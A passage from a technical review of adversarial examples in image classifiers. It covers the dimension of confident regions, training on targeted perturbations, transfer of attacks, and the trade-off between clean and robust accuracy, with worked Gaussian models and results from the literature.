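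For thirty equally spaced Gaussian classes with means of length 10 and unit noise, the ratio of lengths would be about 1.25, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 on Food-30. Unequal distances between the classes could easily explain the higher ratios. The attack settings may also have contributed, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size for untargeted attacks but kept it fixed for targeted ones.

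### Regions of confident classification

A target class can be close to an input because the class's region extends almost everywhere in input space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose this as the origin of adversarial examples. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from a uniform random noise image and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9.

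They measured the dimension of these samples with the participation ratio and a nearest-neighbour estimate. The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. It equals the number of coordinates if all variances are equal, and 1 if only one variance is nonzero. The nearest-neighbour estimate uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower limit when the dimension is high. The results for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 coordinates, were as follows.

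| Measure | Standard network | Most robust networks | Natural images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 3,060 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | at least 500 | about 150 | 20 to 24 |

On ImageNet, the participation ratio of a standard network's confident regions was above 130,000 out of 150,528, while that of natural classes was about 20. CLIP, which matches images to text, gave similar results even when the text was a string of random letters.

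Salvatore and colleagues use an ellipsoid to explain why a region of high dimension should be close to everything. Let the region be a filled ellipsoid of dimension d in a cube of dimension D, with its centre at a random point of the cube. The difference between the centre and another random point has a variance of 1/6 in every coordinate. The D − d directions outside the ellipsoid contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own d directions, the point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that distance. Treating it as a sphere of radius R, the root mean square of its semi-axes, gives

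expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

For semi-axes between 6 and 30, Salvatore and colleagues report that the squared distance falls from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension. (The formula itself gives about 11 at full dimension, because a sphere is a poor substitute for such an elongated ellipsoid.)

A squared distance of 50 corresponds to a length of about 7, much longer than a typical attack. The benchmark budget for CIFAR-10 permits an ℓ2 length of at most 1.7, and Ford and colleagues' attack on a single CIFAR-10 image had a length of only 0.16. The ellipsoid model explains why distance depends on dimension, but not why adversarial examples are so close.

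To test the idea on real networks, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of different robustness. The more robust networks had confident regions of lower dimension, and these regions were further from random noise. The squared distance rose from near zero for the highest dimensions to about 600 for the lowest. The regions were slightly closer to natural images than to noise, but the two distances were strongly correlated. In the most robust networks, a few samples from the classes with the lowest dimension looked like horses, dogs or deer, whereas most other samples looked like noise.

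The correlation is informative, but the sampling method probably accounts for part of it. The samples start as uniform noise, which has a participation ratio close to the maximum. If the network becomes confident after a tiny step, the samples are still almost pure noise and keep that ratio, so a short distance produces a high measured dimension. The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give correctly classified images a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7, while standard networks often give real images more than 0.95. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) describes a method that doesn't depend on how widely the samples scatter. It searches random flat slices of the input space and finds how many dimensions a slice needs to reliably contain an image that the network assigns to the class with 50% probability.

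The Gaussian model predicts the high dimension of a standard network's regions. With linear scores, the inputs that a classifier confidently assigns to a class are those that satisfy a set of inequalities, and they normally form a region with the full dimension of the space. This holds whether the class means are close together or far apart, so high dimension alone cannot make a classifier fragile. In Tanay and Griffin's half-image problem, the confident region for "white" has all 10,000 dimensions and contains noise images whose right half is somewhat brighter than grey, yet an attacker still needs a perturbation of length 35 to move a real black image to the boundary. This is a counterexample to Salvatore and colleagues' suggestion that robustness requires low-dimensional regions, at least as a general rule.

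The robust networks are harder to fit into the Gaussian model. If the scores were linear and pixel values had no limits, moving from noise towards a class would change an image in at most K − 1 directions, which is nine for CIFAR-10. The samples would keep their full spread in all other directions, so the participation ratio could not fall to 250. Limits on pixel values can also reduce the spread, because a long step pushes many pixels to pure black or white in every sample. Unless this effect accounts for most of the fall in the participation ratio, adversarial training must have given the networks strongly curved regions that no set of linear scores can produce.

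## Training on targeted perturbations labelled with their target

In the two-Gaussian model, the shortest attack runs along w, the direction the classifier learned from the data. If deep networks behave similarly, a perturbation aimed at a class should contain information about that class, and a second network should be able to learn the class from perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019.

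### An apparently mislabelled training set

Ilyas and colleagues proceeded in five steps.

1. Train a network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network predict it.
3. Replace the image's label with the target, so that a slightly perturbed dog might get the label "frog".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
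5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10 they used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which allows a typical change of 0.009 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. They also used a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and an ℓ2 budget of 3. In one version they drew each target at random from all the classes. In the other, they gave each class a fixed target, so that every perturbed dog image was labelled "frog", for example.

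| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, visible dogs are equally common under every label, so an image's visible content is almost useless for predicting its label. With fixed targets, a visible dog perfectly predicts the label "frog" during training. A network that relied on visible content would label every test dog a frog and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is therefore more surprising than the higher accuracy with random targets.

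### What a linear classifier learns from random targets

In the two-Gaussian model, the attacker changes an input x with target t = ±1 to

x′ = x + εt w/‖w‖.

Suppose the second learner simply averages label times input and uses the result as its weight vector, which makes it the nearest-centroid classifier. Because t² = 1,

average of t x′ = average of t x + ε w/‖w‖.

If the targets are random, t is unrelated to x, so the first average tends to zero as the number of examples grows. This leaves a multiple of w, so the second classifier makes the same predictions as the first.

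With finitely many examples, the first average is not exactly zero. In the ten-thousand-coordinate example, where μ has length 3, a perturbation of length 1 changes each coordinate by 0.01. With 10,000 relabelled inputs, the first average also has length about 1 and is nearly perpendicular to μ. The learned weight vector is then about 45 degrees away from μ, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs is Φ(3 cos 45°), or 98.3%. With 1,000 inputs, the accuracy would be about 82%.

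However, this success does not require a non-robust feature. A perturbation of length 1 cannot reverse a signal of length 3, so the feature is robust at that budget. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the target labels are random, the feature is uncorrelated with them before the perturbation. A budget of 0.1 is far too small to turn a cat into a dog, but it shifts the feature by 0.1 towards the target in every image, which creates a slight correlation that a learner can pick up.

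This reply was part of a discussion in the online journal *Distill*, which published six comments on the experiment. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), estimated how much this mechanism contributes in practice. With random targets, robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy.

### Fixed targets reverse the original signal

With two classes, a fixed target means t = −y. The average of t x is then −μ instead of zero, and the learner obtains

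−μ + ε w/‖w‖.

With equal noise, w points along μ, and the sum is (ε/‖μ‖ − 1)μ. This sum points the wrong way unless ε exceeds ‖μ‖, in which case the perturbation moves the class mean across the boundary and the new label is arguably correct. For smaller ε, the equal-noise model predicts that training with fixed targets will produce a classifier that is nearly always wrong, but the CIFAR-10 result contradicts this.

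Unequal noise across coordinates can explain the result. In the earlier two-coordinate example, with mean (2, 0.02) and noise standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the attack changes almost only the second coordinate. With a budget of 0.1, the inputs relabelled +1 have a mean of about −2 in the first coordinate and 0.08 in the second.

Plain averaging still fails here, because −2 is much larger in magnitude than 0.08. But the Bayes-optimal rule for the relabelled data has weights of about (−2, 800). Its first weight has the wrong sign, but it relies mostly on the second coordinate, where the relabelled classes are much better separated. The following accuracies on ordinary inputs come from a direct calculation.

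| ℓ2 budget | Weights learned from fixed targets | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | (−2, 0) | 2.3% |
| 0.04 | (−2, 200) | 50% |
| 0.06 | (−2, 400) | 81% |
| 0.1 | (−2, 800) | 93% |

The perturbation must not only reverse the weak coordinate but also make it predict the new labels better than the strong coordinate does. Training with fixed targets therefore succeeds only if the perturbation budget is large enough to reverse some features and the learner gives those features enough weight.

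The original signal sometimes outweighs the perturbation. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the experiment with several datasets and attacks. They drew random targets only from the nine wrong classes, so every label was wrong.

| Attack and targets | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, random | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
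| ℓ2, fixed | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| ℓ∞, random | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| ℓ∞, fixed | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| A few pixels, random | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| A few pixels, fixed | 0.7% | 1.3% | 16.8% |

With fixed targets, training on ℓ∞ perturbations of MNIST gives accuracy no better than guessing. Training on images with a few pixels changed gives accuracy near zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, as expected if the network learns the visible shapes with the wrong labels. So the experiment gives the clearest evidence for useful non-robust features on CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet.

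### Extending the calculation to two-layer networks

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki also proved a version of the averaging formula for a network with one hidden layer. They assumed leaky ReLUs (which multiply negative inputs by a small constant), fixed output weights, unlimited training time and training inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Under these conditions, an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that the network makes the same predictions as a linear rule whose weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

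An attack on this rule's boundary adds a multiple of the weighted sum to an image. After training on the relabelled images, the second network's rule has the same two terms as before, a weighted average of t x and ε w/‖w‖. With random targets and many examples, the second term dominates for most inputs, but not for inputs that closely resemble only a few training images.

For training inputs of equal length, the theorem requires the cosine between any two to be below 1/(3N), where N is the number of training examples. This very strict condition cannot hold when N exceeds the input dimension d, as in CIFAR-10. The theorem also limits the perturbation budget to order √(d/N).

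To remove any trace of real images, Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to pictures of random noise. In a test with artificial data, they drew the first network's training inputs and labels at random, so there was no pattern to generalise to new inputs. They then trained a second network on 10,000 perturbed noise inputs, each with 10,000 coordinates. The second network reproduced 99% of the first network's training labels, although it had seen none of the inputs they belonged to. Perturbations can therefore carry labels that a network has memorised. With real data, networks trained on perturbed noise classified about 30% of MNIST digits correctly, but did no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

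*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), a second paper by the same three researchers, places no condition on the data distribution. It allows ordinary ReLUs, any training time and the usual one-step gradient attack, but the hidden layer must be very wide, with a width that grows at least like d². Training such a network barely changes each individual weight, which is known as lazy training. Nearly all hidden units that are active for an input before training are still active for it afterwards.

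For the simplest loss, which is just minus the label times the output, the trained network's output at an input z is then approximately

(T/N) Σₙ yₙ Φ(xₙ, z) (xₙ·z),

where T is the training time. For ReLUs, Φ(xₙ, z) is the probability that a random hidden unit is active for both xₙ and z (it is not the Gaussian probability Φ(t) used elsewhere). If this factor were constant, the formula would be the nearest-centroid rule again. Because it is larger for similar inputs, training images that resemble z count for more.

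The gradient at an image is likewise a weighted sum of all the training images plus a remainder, which becomes relatively small in high dimension. By the theorem, the first and second networks agree on z with high probability if their approximate outputs have the same sign and are both far enough from zero. More coordinates and more training examples help the outputs get far enough from zero. More examples help especially when the perturbations are added to real images, because the content of those images then has to average out.

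Kumano and colleagues tested this on the two-Gaussian model, with a mean of 0.3 in each of up to 100 coordinates, unit noise and 1,000 examples. They trained the second network on the perturbations alone, without the inputs they were made for. It agreed better with the first network as the dimension grew, and a width of about 100 was enough for the theorem's prediction to hold. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, and the features it identifies in a perturbation are the training images. A deep network can learn more abstract patterns, such as textures or parts of objects, and Kumano and colleagues list this as a limitation.

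### Adversarial noise from an untrained network

Adversarial perturbations can contain information about the label even when the network is untrained. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied untargeted one-step perturbations, each paired with the original label of its image. It proved that, for a two-layer network with random weights, a linear boundary separates the perturbations of the two classes with high probability.

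A ReLU network's gradient at x is WᵀDa, where W contains the hidden weights, a contains the output weights, and D switches off the hidden units that are inactive at x. About half the units are active for any input, so the gradient's dot product with Wᵀa, the vector obtained with every unit switched on, is close to ½, with fluctuations that shrink as the width and the dimension grow. All the gradients lie at roughly 45 degrees to Wᵀa. An untargeted attack multiplies the gradient by minus the label and a positive number, so the perturbations of the two classes fall on opposite sides of a boundary perpendicular to Wᵀa.

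Zhang and colleagues extended the proof to networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values during training. In experiments outside this regime, including ones with larger learning rates, multi-step attacks and adversarially trained networks, a linear classifier could no longer separate the perturbations perfectly. But it was still much more accurate on them than the best linear classifier was on the original images.

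The perturbations are easy to separate because the attacker used the labels to make them, so their separability does not show that they contain useful features of the images. For a random network, Wᵀa is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and a classifier that uses it would fail on ordinary images. The test on ordinary images is therefore an essential part of the relabelled-data experiment.

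### Perturbations from which nothing generalises

Other adversarial examples contain nothing a second network can use. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed them for a CIFAR-10 network using ten more networks of the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights. At each step, the attack pushes the first network's prediction towards the target class while keeping the other ten networks' predictions on the true class.

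In a linear version, let each trained classifier have weights wᵢ = w* + uᵢ, where w* is common to all of them and uᵢ is random and specific to one. Pushing the first classifier towards t adds a multiple of t w₁, and keeping the others on y = −t subtracts their average weight vector. The common part cancels, so the perturbation lies almost entirely along u₁. If u₁ is perpendicular to μ and to the other classifiers' weights, the perturbation affects only the first classifier. In relabelled training with fixed targets, the useful term ε w/‖w‖ then disappears and −μ remains.

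The networks behaved as this calculation predicts. For each image, Nakkiran used the next class as the target, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. The last column gives test accuracy measured against these shifted labels, so a dog counts as correct if the network labels it "frog".

| Attack | Fools the first network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after relabelled training | Accuracy on shifted labels |
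|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran also built a problem with no non-robust features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

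Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing overfitting and other faults will therefore not remove the vulnerability. Nakkiran's evidence is compatible with this. He used an ℓ2 budget five times that of the original experiment, so his results do not show whether such perturbations can be as short as those that exploit useful features.

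They also argue that networks trained with fixed targets rely more on the non-robust patterns than on the visible ones, because in their own tests the networks' predictions matched the true labels more often than the shifted ones. The PGD rows of the table support this for the ℓ2 attack but not for the ℓ∞ attack, where the new network's predictions matched the shifted labels more often.

### Does the first network's knowledge leak into the data?

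The perturbations come from a trained network, so the second network might be copying the first instead of finding patterns in the data. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. He trained a network on unmodified images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set.

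The two-Gaussian model with equal noise shows how this is possible. Suppose we keep only the inputs that the optimal rule misclassifies and label them with its wrong predictions. Every input then lies on the side of the boundary that matches its label. In the ten-thousand-coordinate example, the average of label times input points along μ and has length 0.28. With enough such examples, the averaging learner recovers the optimal rule, even though every label is wrong and no input is perturbed.

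Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. They say that explaining the result as a transfer of features amounts to their own hypothesis. The second network could not do well on new images if those features did not generalise.

This is a good answer to the claim that the perturbations contain only faults of the first network. It does not show that the features are non-robust, since a robust feature can also leak through random targets or a model's errors. Fixed targets are again the better evidence because they use the whole training set instead of a selection of unusual images, so the robust features still indicate the original class.

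Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature requires only a correlation with the label that an attacker can remove or reverse. Goh (2019) points out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that the sum of a robust pattern and a useless but easily changed one meets this definition. Nakkiran similarly considers the definition vacuous because every distribution has features that meet it. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows these mixtures but argue that the experiment rules them out as the explanation, because with fixed targets an attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part, and the second network would learn the robust part with the wrong label.

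All these experiments train the second network on class labels, so they do not test how widely useful the patterns are. A pattern that helps this network may be of little use to one trained differently, for example to fill in missing parts of images.

### Why attacks transfer between models

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed in 2014 that linearity explains why attacks transfer between models. For two linear classifiers with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, a perturbation of length ε along w₁ changes the second classifier's score by ε‖w₂‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between w₁ and w₂. A direct attack on the second classifier, along w₂, would change the score by the same amount with length ε cos φ.

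If two classifiers in the ten-thousand-coordinate example learn by averaging separate samples of 10,000 training inputs each, the random part of each weight vector has length 1, the common part has length 3, and cos φ is 0.9. With about 1,100 inputs each, both parts have length 3 and cos φ is 0.5. The model therefore predicts that attacks transfer better between classifiers trained on more data.

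Ilyas and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on shared features in deep networks. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that then classified ordinary test images more accurately were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's perturbations, which neither transfer nor support learning, fit the same trend. But there were only five architectures, and some may resemble the ResNet-50 more than others, which could raise both their accuracy and how often its adversarial examples fool them. Nakkiran's result is stronger evidence because it keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the perturbation.

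The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports another sign of shared structure, which is that the shortest perturbations for different images lie close to a low-dimensional space. The survey takes this to suggest that deep networks mainly use simple, brittle features of the data.

Adversarial examples may also come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose a network stores 1,000 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. Two such directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.08 in absolute value. If an attacker changes every feature by 0.02, choosing the signs so that the effects on one chosen feature add up, the reading of that feature shifts by about 1.6, enough to make an absent feature seem present.

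In a second network with an independent arrangement of the same features, those signs would be effectively random, and the typical shift would be only 0.06. This kind of attack would transfer only between networks that arrange their features similarly, and it would not need a pattern that predicts the class in ordinary images. If superposition were the main cause of transfer, we would expect some perturbations to transfer well without supporting relabelled training. Nakkiran's perturbations neither transfer well nor support relabelled training, so they do not help us decide between the two explanations.

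## The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy

If a classifier gains accuracy from non-robust features, it should lose some of that accuracy when it is made robust. The loss was small in the two-coordinate example, where the clean error rose from 0.23% to 2.25%. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a problem in which no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, however much data it learns from.

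### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features comes from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Setting d = 10,000 and η = 0.03 gives the same weak features as the earlier ten-thousand-coordinate example.

The average of the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, because independent noise partly cancels. Its sign therefore matches the label with probability Φ(η√d), which here is Φ(3), or 99.87%. If p is 95%, the strong feature predicts the label much more accurately than any single weak feature but less accurately than their average.

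An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution of the other class. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that against this attacker, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p).

To see why, let a be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. The clean error is pa + (1−p)b. Take an input of class +1 whose strong feature is right. After the attack, it looks exactly like a clean input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gives the attacked input its original label when it would misclassify that clean input, which happens with probability b, averaged over the two classes. By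 the same argument, attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong get their original label with probability a. The classifier's accuracy under the attack is therefore pb + (1−p)a, which is at most p/(1−p) times the clean error because p is at least one half.

For p = 95%, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. The strong feature alone gives 95% clean accuracy. To reach 99%, a classifier has to correct at least four fifths of the strong feature's mistakes by following the weak features when the two disagree, and the attack makes them disagree on nearly every input.

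Simple rules come very close to this limit. Let z be the sum of the weak features divided by 100, so that it has mean 3 in class +1 and standard deviation 1. The table gives direct calculations for rules that predict the sign of c·x₁ + z and use only the sign of the strong feature x₁.

| Weight c on the strong feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 0.1% |
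| 0.49 (Bayes-optimal) | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 15% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 95.8% | 80% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues also show that, for slightly larger η and p up to 97.5%, a linear support vector machine trained on the clean distribution has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training instead gives the weak features zero weight, which brings both accuracies to p.

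### Which assumptions produce the trade-off

The trade-off exists only if the strong feature is imperfect. If p = 1, the factor p/(1−p) is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. A rule that uses only the strong feature is right on every input, even against an attacker with any budget below 1. The trade-off also shrinks as p approaches 1, because giving up the weak features lowers clean accuracy by at most 1 − p, which is a tenth of a percentage point when p = 99.9%.

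The weak features' means also have to be smaller than the budget. A feature is still worth using if the attacker can only weaken it, as with the second coordinate of the tilted-boundary example. With 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.01, the rule with c = 0.74 has 99.2% robust accuracy and 99.93% clean accuracy, which is only 0.02 percentage points below the maximum.

The choice of norm also matters, because the strong feature is the robust one only against an ℓ∞ attacker. Reversing all the weak features takes an ℓ2 perturbation of length 6, while reversing the strong feature takes only 2. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 can reduce the strong feature to zero, but a classifier that averages the weak features still has 97.7% robust accuracy at that length.

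*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, because the perturbation can change which class is more probable. The result therefore depends, as in the two-Gaussian model, on judging the classifier by the original label instead of by the error-region definition.

### What adversarial training costs image networks

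Tsipras and colleagues measured the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training networks against PGD attacks with different ℓ∞ budgets. In each row, robust accuracy is measured at the budget used in training.

| ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

The trade-off remained when clean images were mixed into the training data. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, training on half clean and half perturbed images raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. On MNIST, adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy at a budget of 0.1, and lowered it by about two percentage points at 0.3.

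They also looked for the toy model's mechanism in linear classifiers that separate 5s from 7s in MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels made it more accurate but less robust. These results agree closely with the toy model, but they cover only linear classifiers.

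The drop in clean accuracy from robust training on CIFAR-10 has since become much smaller. These figures come from the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, published 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Most robust network | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Ensemble with the highest clean accuracy | 95.2% | 68.1% |

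The gap in clean accuracy between the standard network and the adversarially trained one has fallen from 7.6 points in 2018 to 1.1 now. However, the most robust network is much larger than the standard one and trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. A standard network with the same advantages might be more accurate, so 1.1 points probably understates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. The ensemble is more accurate than the listed standard network on clean images, but it also combines two large networks, and its robust member trained on 50 million synthetic images.

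Clean and robust accuracy rose together between 2018 and 2026. In the toy model, a classifier at the limit of the trade-off can't improve one without lowering the other. The networks of 2018 must therefore have been far from any such limit, and most of their loss of clean accuracy was avoidable.

Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. The most robust CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports strong results from adversarial training of larger networks on ImageNet.

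### Are image classes too far apart for a trade-off?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image data do not force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image of another class.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget |
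|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and restricted ImageNet. In every case, the smallest distance is more than twice the budget.

They then proved that such a gap makes it possible for a classifier to be both perfectly accurate and robust. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier chooses the class of the nearest possible input. If an attacker moves an input by less than r, it stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction stays correct. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on the attacker's change.

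Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Their theorem does not apply to the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, because that problem's strong feature is sometimes wrong and its Gaussian distributions overlap. Yang and colleagues add that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires a perturbation budget of at least 2η, while the budgets used in practice are much smaller than the measured distances between classes.

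But η and the measured distances are different quantities. η is half the average difference between the classes in one feature, while the ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any pixel between two particular images. In high dimension, noise alone makes the ℓ∞ distance large. By direct calculation, if we drew 50,000 inputs from the ten-thousand-coordinate example, the closest pair from opposite classes would be about 4.4 apart. That is over 70 times the budget of 0.06, a larger ratio than in any of the four image datasets. With an imperfect strong feature added, the trade-off would be severe even though the inputs would be no closer together.

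A finite sample can be well separated even when the distribution forces a trade-off. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible inputs, while their measurements cover only the available images. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes must be rare, because the test images are also far from the training images of other classes. A test sample from the toy model would also pass this check. The measurements show that some function is accurate and robust on these particular images, but not that anyone could find it from the training images alone.

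Human vision is better evidence that the trade-off for photographs is small. People still recognise an image after a change of 8/255 per pixel, so the features they use must be robust to changes of that size. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use non-robust features that people ignore. If so, the accuracy a network must lose to become robust might be about as large as the networks' lead over people.

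### Costs that come from data and training

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images, these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. With standard training, the same network correctly classified 93.8% of clean test images. The adversarially trained network was therefore both accurate and robust on the training set, but it generalised poorly.

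Better generalisation can improve both clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output near each training image. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. There, adding dropout to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies the difficulty as learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies how much extra data can help.

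When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a few MNIST images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, because the perturbed images acted as useful additional data. With larger training sets, it reduced clean accuracy instead. This seems to conflict with a shortage of data being the whole explanation for the trade-off, since we would then expect the loss of accuracy to shrink as data was added. But their largest training sets were ordinary benchmark datasets, while the recent gains on CIFAR-10 came with hundreds of millions of extra images. The loss could well grow as training sets approach benchmark size and shrink when they become much larger.

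The optimisation method may also worsen the trade-off. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives exact learning curves for linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new example. For regression on a single Gaussian class without label noise, standard training can approach the best weights steadily at a constant learning rate, but no constant rate guarantees this with an ℓ2 attacker. Adversarial training behaves like ordinary regression with a learning rate and an ℓ2 penalty that both change during training, so a poor schedule could keep the model from reaching the best robust rule. Sabelli doesn't measure how much clean accuracy a deep network loses this way.

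### Directions that cost nothing to defend

Analyses of Gaussian data with unlimited examples remove the problem of generalisation and show what trade-off remains. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses a close relative of the two-Gaussian model. All inputs come from one Gaussian centred at zero, and the label is the sign of a true score θ₀·x, possibly with noise. The number of examples n and the dimension d tend to infinity at a fixed ratio, which allows an exact calculation of a trained linear classifier's performance. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions already agree well with the theory.

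The robust error is the sum of the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but an attacker can cause it to misclassify. Without label noise, the clean error is the angle between the learned and true weight vectors divided by 180 degrees, measured after rescaling the inputs to have equal variance in every direction. Turning the learned vector towards directions where the attack is weak lowers the boundary error but can increase this angle, and therefore the clean error.

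When all features are of one type, equally variable and equally exposed to attack, a classifier has no better features to rely on. Tanner and colleagues prove that adversarial training then makes almost no difference to clean or robust error once n is much larger than d. This is consistent with the two-Gaussian formula w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, in which equal noise makes the robust rule point along μ at every attack budget. Kumano proves that, for Gaussian classes with unlimited data, the robust rule loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy whenever it points in a different direction from the Bayes-optimal rule. This happens when the signal is spread over directions with different amounts of noise.

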